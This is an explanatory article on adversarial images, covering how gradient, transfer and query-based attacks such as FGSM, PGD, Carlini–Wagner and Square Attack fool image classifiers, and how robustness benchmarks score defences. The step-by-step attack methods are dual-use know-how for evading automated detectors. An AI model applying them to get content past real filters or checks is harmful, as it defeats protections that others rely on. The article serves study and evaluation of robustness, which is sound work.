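# Adversarial test sets and the gap between neural network decisions and human judgement on perturbed images

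## What an adversarial image is

An adversarial image is one that a search procedure has altered, or generated from scratch, to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The search usually starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes it so slightly that people still name the same object, but the classifier assigns it to another category. Machine learning researchers mostly say "adversarial example", which also covers sound, text and computer files. They produce adversarial images in bulk to test classifiers, and they count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label the image had before the alteration.

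RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers that researchers have tried to protect against such alterations, includes one ordinary network for comparison. It is a WideResNet-28-10, a common design for image recognition, trained without any defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attack program can shift every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A program that always answered "cat" would score 10% under the same attack, because one test image in ten shows a cat and no alteration could change the program's answer.

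### From pixels to an answer

A digital image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list, written x, and returns a probability p(c | x) for every category c. The probabilities sum to 1, and the classifier's answer is the category with the highest probability.

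A neural network builds this function from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025, in the survey *A decade of adversarial examples*). Each layer of units passes its outputs to the next, and the last layer outputs the probabilities.

To find good weights, developers need a measure of the network's error, called the loss. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct category. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training uses the gradient to lower the average loss over a large set of labelled images. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm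 called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

The same algorithm can compute slopes for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 3,072 slopes, and anyone who has the network can use them to tell which colour values to raise or lower to make the correct answer less probable. Most attacks start from this calculation.

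Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into ten regions, one for each answer. Neighbouring regions meet at a decision boundary, where two categories tie for the highest probability. A good score on ordinary test images shows that most of them lie on the correct side of the boundaries, but not how far from the boundaries they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate this with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of points without a mistake. A small square around each point represents slightly altered versions of it, and the line cuts through several of the squares. The corners on the opposite side of the line from their point represent adversarial images.

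### The discovery of 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network can recognise a photograph but misclassify a copy that people cannot tell from it. Until then, it had seemed safe to assume that decision boundaries lay too far from ordinary photographs for this to happen. For a given image x and a wrong label l, the researchers searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign l to x + r, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find an approximate solution.

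"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes small changes to images that make a network misclassify them. The researchers found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One was AlexNet, a large network that recognises objects in photographs. It labelled altered pictures of quite different things "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255.

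Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of two small networks dropped to 0% when the group distorted the images by about 0.06 on average, in directions it had searched for. The same networks made no errors on images with larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even when the group raised the standard deviation to 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable, about half of them still got the correct label. These networks could tolerate a large change in almost any direction, but a small change in a few particular directions made them fail. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find those directions by chance, which may be why nobody had noticed the problem.

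Adversarial images made against one network can also fool another network trained on different data, an effect researchers now call transfer. To test for this, the group split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial images against a network from the first half, enlarged the distortion to 0.1, and tested the images on a network trained only on the second half. It got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for images with random noise of the same size.

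Fooling a learned classifier was an older idea. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The same line of security research also produced a gradient attack on neural networks in 2013, described in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the year is that of the online copy). The attack altered malicious PDF files to get them past a detector. It only added keywords, since removing content can break a file. With 5 to 10 additions, almost every malicious file got past a linear classifier.

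They also changed a handwritten "3" into an image that a classifier labelled "7". The limit on the change represented the attacker's effort, and the digit did not have to keep looking like a 3. One version of the attack favoured images resembling genuine 7s, and its result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Szegedy and colleagues instead used the limit to keep the change invisible. Later work took the mathematical distance limit from both groups, and the two reasons for it are easy to confuse.

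### The formal definition

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to the image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the definition in its usual form. For an image x whose correct label is y, an attack succeeds if it finds a δ with

argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The first condition is that the most probable category for the altered image is wrong. The second is that the size of the perturbation stays within a budget, ε. Each altered pixel value must also stay between 0 and the maximum valid value.

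The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of a whole list of changes as a single number. The two most common are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated by squaring all the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. If a perturbation changes three values by 3, −4 and 0, its L-infinity norm is 4 and its L2 norm is 5.

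The most common limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images is an L-infinity norm of 8/255. A colour value of 100 can then become anything from 92 to 108, and each of the image's 3,072 values can change independently. With 17 settings per value, there are about 10^3,780 possible images around a single original, far too many to check one by one. The usual L2 limit is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which lets an attacker move every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255 or a single value by 127 steps. The L-infinity limit therefore permits a faint texture over the whole picture, while the L2 limit may allow a few conspicuous dots.

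*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for measuring the size of a perturbation with the L-infinity norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and so discard any detail finer than 1/255. A sensible classifier should give the same answer to two images that differ by less than the file can record. This argument supports budgets below 1/255. At 8/255 the file does record the difference, so the budget has to be justified by what people see.

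### Threat models

A budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "ostrich" (a targeted attack). The budget normally defines the attacker's capabilities. A white-box attacker knows the complete model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, following the principle from cryptography that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret.

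Real attackers rarely face a limit on pixel changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers put up with cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight, so the pirate doesn't need to make the changes invisible. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition of an adversarial input as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an existing image. They regard most research on small perturbations as the study of abstract games that aren't tied to any particular security problem.

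Carlini and colleagues largely accept that the pixel limit is unrealistic, but they defend it as well defined and expect a model that fails under it to fail under more realistic conditions too. They also list reasons for the research that do not involve criminals, such as comparing machines with people. On some tasks, a classifier makes fewer ordinary mistakes than people do, yet small perturbations can reduce its accuracy to chance. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that machines and people reach decisions in fundamentally different ways. This comparison requires that people still give the altered image its original label, but it hardly matters whether a real attacker would use such an image.

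### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the usual data sets

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images x for which it labels x + δ correctly for every δ within the budget. The budget always includes δ = 0, so an image that the classifier mislabels when unaltered counts as an error in both scores, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

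Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large networks. Testers instead run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This count is an upper bound on the true number, because a better attack might succeed where these did not. RobustBench uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

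Papers on adversarial images often use the same three image collections. The table below gives a budget for each. Mądry and colleagues used the MNIST budget, and Croce and colleagues set the other two for their leaderboard.

| Data set | Content | Usual image size | Numbers per image | Usual L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.3 (about 76/255) |
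| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 |

The MNIST budget is much larger than the others. Goodfellow and colleagues had justified a similar one, 0.25, arguing that each pixel in these images encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits through a lot of grey. But a simple attack with a budget of 0.3 cut the accuracy of an ordinary network trained by Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%.

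Researchers test defences mainly on CIFAR-10. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the top entry has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from 0.0%. It still misclassifies about one test image in four under perturbations within the budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, so its budgets have become the field's working definition of a small change.

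### The assumption about human labels

All these scores compare the classifier's prediction on the altered image with the label of the original. They make sense only if every image within the budget keeps the original's human label, the category most people would give it. Szegedy and colleagues assumed this when they wrote that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows. Croce and colleagues say the budgets in the literature are "chosen such that the true label should stay the same".

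*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes explicit the assumption that small perturbations don't change the label people would give an image. It introduces an oracle, O, which returns that label, or a special mark if the image shows nothing recognisable. In the broadest sense, an adversarial image is any x* on which the classifier f and the oracle disagree, f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This definition is ideal, but applying it requires people to label every altered image. A perturbation budget ε avoids this if we assume that O(x + δ) = O(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, because a computer can then reuse the original label and run the whole test alone.

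Whether the equation holds has to be tested, because it depends on the budget, the images and the people, and no property of the norm guarantees it. It must fail for large budgets. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. It can also fail at much smaller budgets. If two pictures from different categories differ by no more than 2ε in any value, the picture halfway between them lies within the budget of both, and it cannot keep both labels.

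Many arguments also rest on the assumption that perturbations leave human perception unaffected. Trusov and colleagues infer from it that there must be a function from images to correct labels that perturbations do not disturb, and that a network could in principle learn it. This reasoning is sound wherever the assumption is true. Salvatore and colleagues are a little more careful. They write that networks are still far less robust than human vision, at least in the sense that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The qualification is important because the search for perturbations uses the network's gradient to find its weak spots, and nobody can compute a gradient for a person.

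Tramèr and colleagues give evidence that the assumption sometimes fails on MNIST at commonly used perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives similar evidence for CIFAR-10. When a perturbation changes the label people give an image, the usual scoring marks a classifier that agrees with them as wrong and one that keeps the original label as right.

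## Finding a perturbation with the model's gradient

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value in an image. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent look for the perturbation that raises the loss most within a fixed size limit. The L-BFGS search, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

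In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the correct label, y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label, t, and lowers the loss for t until the classifier outputs t.

### A worked example with a linear score

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a classifier computes the score

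s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

for a CIFAR-10 image, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The slope of the score for each colour value is then simply that value's weight.

The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, and wants the classifier to label a cat as a dog. They lower every value that has a positive weight by 0.0314 and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01 = 0.000314, but the 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96. An image that started with a score of 0.5 ends at −0.46, and the classifier labels it a dog.

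Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.0314, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n independent terms of size a has a standard deviation of a√n, which here is 0.000314 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation changes the score by about 55 times that amount. To turn a score of 0.5 negative, the noise would have to shift it by almost 29 standard deviations. Brightening the whole picture by 8 steps also leaves the score unchanged if half the weights are positive and half negative.

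Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a budget of ε, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn. Adding more inputs makes this shift larger, but no single value changes by more than ε. For weights of equal size, the advantage over random signs is √n, which is about 388 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. They also used this calculation to explain why adversarial images exist, and it led them directly to an attack on neural networks.

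### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats a neural network as if it were linear around the image. The attacker supplies the image, its correct label, the network and a budget, and computes

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL lists its slope for each colour value. The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range. For a targeted attack, they use the loss for the label t and subtract the perturbation instead of adding it. Either way, the calculation needs only one backward pass through the network.

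For a linear classifier with two categories, no perturbation within the budget does more damage than the one FGSM finds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the unaltered digits and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM with a budget of ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) repeats these figures. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, so each colour value changed by about one step out of 255. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM produced with a budget of 0.25,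 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM's weakness is that it measures the slopes only once, at the original image. A network's loss is curved, so a direction that raises it at first may stop doing so before the step ends. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that on some data sets even a very large ε left some images correctly classified.

Single-step FGSM is less reliable when the attack must produce a particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It always caused an error, but it produced a randomly chosen wrong label only 2% of the time. When they applied the same rule in many small steps, it produced the chosen label 99% of the time.

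### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Repeating FGSM in small steps gives the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced. Mądry and colleagues used a version called projected gradient descent (PGD), which has become the standard white-box attack. The original method starts from the unaltered image and PGD from a random point near it, although researchers often treat the two as the same, according to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026). PGD works as follows:

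1. Add random noise within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the slopes of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where xᵗ is the image after t rounds and Π is the projection in step 4. For an L-infinity budget, projection only means clipping. Take a colour value that the budget allows to rise to 108, with a step size of 2. If it has reached 107 and the slope still points upwards, the next step would take it to 109, and the projection puts it back to 108. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. The attack also keeps every value within the valid range of the image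 format.

PGD returns an image within the budget, whether or not that image fools the network. The tester then runs the classifier on it and compares the prediction with the original label.

Critics of the sign function point out that it treats a value with a steep slope the same as one with an almost flat slope, and so discards information that might help on a curved surface. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), describes a variant called Raw Gradient Descent that keeps the relative sizes of the slopes. The variant's developers found that it consistently did better than PGD. Most published tests still use the sign version, in which the step size directly sets how far each value moves.

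### Step size and random restarts

A tester has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of starting points, and a bad choice weakens the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical setup of 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Four steps in one direction take a pixel value from the original to the edge of the budget, so 20 steps leave plenty of room to change direction.

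Steps that are too long overshoot. *RAID* (2025), a test of programs that detect AI-generated images, found that with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the attack succeeded 64.8% of the time with a step of 0.01, 57.6% with 0.03 and 40.1% with 0.05. The budget is only about 0.031, so a step of 0.05 can move a value from the middle of the permitted range past its edge. At twice the budget, a step of 0.03 worked best of the three. These rates also depend on how well the attack transfers, since the researchers measured them on detectors they had left out of the attack.

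Steps can also be too short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a test on tables of cybersecurity data in which PGD, with a step of 0.01, did less damage than FGSM, even though PGD is supposed to be a refinement of it. FGSM reaches the edge of the budget in a single step, while a series of short steps may never get there. PGD became steadily stronger as the researchers lengthened the step, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05. They regard the effect as specific to this kind of data, but a tester who had tried only the 0.01 step would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

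A later version, Auto-PGD, removes the need to choose a step size. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it starts with steps of twice the budget and checks progress at set points. When progress is poor, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far. Auto-PGD is part of AutoAttack, the set of attacks used to compute the RobustBench scores.

Because PGD only climbs from its current point, it can also get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the budget. Random restarts make this less likely by running the attack from several random points and keeping the most damaging result. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared three starts per image with the average of single runs and found that the extra starts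 raised the success rate on all four of its data sets.

Mądry and colleagues studied how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as points chosen at random, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist, but their evidence makes it unlikely that more restarts alone would have found one for those images and networks.

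### Searching for the smallest perturbation

An attack with a fixed budget tests whether a perturbation within that budget can make the model misclassify an image. Some attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that does so, and a tester can compare its size with any budget afterwards.

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was of this kind. To find a small perturbation r that gives x + r a chosen label l, they combined the two aims into a single quantity and minimised

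c|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation, and the second falls as the network moves towards label l. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, and if c is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The researchers therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c to find the closest image with label l. For each value they used L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation. The method is also slow because each image requires many optimisations.

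DeepFool is much faster, because it uses geometry to calculate the length of each step. Suppose there are only two categories and the network's answer depends on whether a score f(x) is positive or negative. If f is linear, the shortest route to the boundary runs straight along the gradient, and the perturbation is

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

In the earlier example with a score of 0.5, this formula changes every value by about 0.016, or 4 out of 255, and brings the score exactly to zero. A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool applies this change, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats until the network's answer changes. With more than two categories, it estimates the distance to the boundary of every other category in each round and moves the image toward the nearest one. The process tends to end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the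 final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across it.

This procedure doesn't use a target label, since it always heads for the nearest decision boundary. It is also greedy, picking the best step each time without looking ahead, so the total perturbation isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible. In practice it did slightly better than the L-BFGS search. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the L2 norm of the image. The FGSM column uses the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

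| Network | Data set | DeepFool | L-BFGS search | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | not run | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | not run | 4.7% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, the L-BFGS search more than 50 seconds, and FGSM 0.18 seconds. Comparing the methods by L2 norm puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because it changes every value by the full budget, which makes the norm large.

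### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the formulation of 2013 and improved its parts. They published versions for three ways of measuring size, of which the L2 version is the basis for the others. It is a targeted attack that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero or less exactly when the network gives the target label. The constant c now multiplies the second term, so the attacker wants the smallest c that still succeeds, and finds it by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

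The main improvement is in f. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* is a review of the field, and the review (2019) calls this the only difference between the two formulations. Szegedy and colleagues had used cross-entropy, which depends on the network's probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used the logits, written Z, which are the raw scores that the last layer converts into probabilities. Their function is

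f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The function f compares the highest score among all other labels with the score of the target t. Once the target leads by κ, a larger lead doesn't lower f any further, so the attacker can concentrate on shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 0 a tie is enough, and a larger κ produces images that the network misclassifies more confidently.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and on handwritten digits cross-entropy needed perturbations between 18% and 34% larger than this function did, depending on the choice of target and on how they kept the pixel values valid. They traced the problem to how the target's probability changes along the line from an original image to an adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. The average slope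 was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial one. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later on, and the search moves rapidly towards the target label without keeping the perturbation small.

They also wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searched over v. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever v is, so they did not need to clip it. Clipping can interfere with optimisation methods that use information from earlier steps. After the search, they rounded each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Some perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them, and in those cases they searched further, changing one value at a time.

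On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack produced a randomly chosen target label every time, with an average L2 perturbation of 0.33. For the hardest target for each image, the average was 0.51, close to the limit of 0.5 that researchers now usually set. For the easiest target, it was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the L-infinity version could make the network assign any label to a photograph by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

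The L2 attack takes a lot of computing time. The comparison of loss functions used 20 values of c and 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image, whereas FGSM takes one. Carlini and Wagner report that the attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, though no image took more than a few minutes. Like every method described here, it follows the gradient on an uneven loss surface, so it can miss a smaller perturbation.

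### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Anyone can confirm a successful attack on an image by running the classifier on the perturbed version and checking that the answer differs from the original label. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one set of choices, did not find such a perturbation. The images that survive a test therefore include every robust one, plus any for which a successful perturbation exists but the attacks missed it, which is why Salvatore and colleagues call measured robust accuracy an upper bound.

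Mądry and colleagues' results show how the bound comes down with effort. They attacked a single MNIST network, which they had trained to resist perturbations, with a budget of 0.3 throughout:

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
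| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Every row is for the same network, so its true robust accuracy was the same throughout and cannot have been above 89.3%. A tester who stopped at FGSM would have reported 95.6%. On CIFAR-10, a similarly trained network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The gaps between strong attacks are usually smaller. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, and they use it where running all of AutoAttack would take too much compute.

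When the loss stops rising, the search may only have reached a local maximum, so a level loss is not enough reason to stop. It is also hard to judge a network's robustness from its loss curve. Durgule recorded the loss at every step for several networks trained to resist attack, and the curves looked much alike even though the robust accuracies differed substantially.

A weak attack can even rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. By DeepFool's measurements, CaffeNet is more robust than GoogLeNet because it needs larger perturbations, but the FGSM figures in the same table give the opposite order. Both methods give only upper bounds on the true distances. DeepFool's figures are closer because it found much smaller perturbations for both networks, but the true order could still be different.

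Defensive distillation, an early defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, failed against a later attack by Carlini and Wagner. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that this made the logits roughly 100 times larger. The probabilities of the wrong labels became so small that the computer often rounded both them and the gradient of the loss to zero. The L-BFGS search then stopped where it began, even though adversarial images still existed. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10 it needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.60 for a random target, compared with 0.33 without the defence.

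More attacks can only lower the upper bound on a network's robustness or leave it unchanged. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's decision. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as sound but substantially harder in practice.

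## Attacks without access to the gradient, and attacks people can see

Every attack described so far is a white-box attack, which needs the network's weights. Companies that sell image recognition usually keep the weights on their own servers, so customers see only the answers. An attacker with only this access can make the perturbation on a different network, called a substitute or surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. They can also send altered images, called queries, to the target and learn from the scores or labels it returns.

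### Transfer from a substitute model

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes a test on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. The researchers knew nothing about its training data or the type of model it used. They perturbed photographs so that their own networks would give a chosen wrong label, then uploaded them to the service. Images made against a single network, VGG-16, misled the service 57% of the time, and images made against several networks at once misled it 76% of the time. Getting the service to give the chosen label was far harder. It returned something close to that label for only 2% of the single-network images and 18% of the multi-network images.

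Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. In most tests, the substitute was ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of perturbed images that each network misclassified. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another.

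| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten plain steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum, four substitutes | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 32.2 | 65.3 |

In the last row VGG-16 and Inception-v3 were themselves among the substitutes, so only the two transformer columns measure transfer.

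Ten plain steps beat FGSM easily on ResNet-50 but do worse on all the other networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the longer search exploits peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Momentum reduces the problem by keeping a running total of past gradients:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)‖₁,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)).

The constant μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and dividing by the sum of the absolute slopes stops any one round from dominating. Slopes that keep the same sign from round to round build up, while those that change sign largely cancel. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced the method. A team that combined it with several substitute models won both the targeted and untargeted tracks of the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

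In random resizing, a form of input variation, the attacker resizes the image by a random amount before each gradient calculation and pads it back to a fixed size, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions. Using an ensemble of substitutes varies the networks instead of the image. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares making an adversarial image to training a model, with the image in place of the model and the substitutes in place of the training data. Just as more training data usually helps a model handle cases it has not seen, more substitutes help an image fool a network it was not made against.

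The best method in the benchmark, OPS, applies random transformations and perturbations during the search. With ResNet-50 as its only substitute, it fooled ViT on 90.6% of the images. But *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input variation can weaken attacks when the substitute is a network trained to resist perturbations, so a tester who uses it by default may overestimate the target's robustness.

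Targeted transfer is harder in this benchmark too. One method produced the chosen label for every image on ResNet-50 but for only 0.9% of them on ViT. The highest rate on ViT was 41.5%, after 300 steps per image.

### Queries that return scores

Some services return a confidence score with each label, so an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value at a time and watching the score. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so one gradient would take about 150,000 queries and a 20-step attack about three million.

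Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, doesn't estimate slopes at all. It searches at random:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. Change the colour values inside it, using the full budget.
3. Query the model with the new image.
4. Keep the change if it makes the correct label less secure, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

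*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) attributes the choice of squares to convolutional filters, which also process small blocks of neighbouring pixels. Most random changes to single pixels would cancel out, as in the earlier linear score example.

On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack with the same kind of budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that it sometimes succeeded more often than white-box attacks, despite having much less access to the model. Gradient searches fail when the gradient is uninformative, but Square Attack can still succeed because it searches randomly without using the gradient. AutoAttack includes it for this reason.

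### Queries that return only a label

If the model returns only a label, most small changes to the original photograph leave that label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing from them. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) avoids this problem with the Boundary Attack. The attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different from the original, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the answer is still wrong. The image therefore travels along the decision boundary as it approaches the original. The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks.

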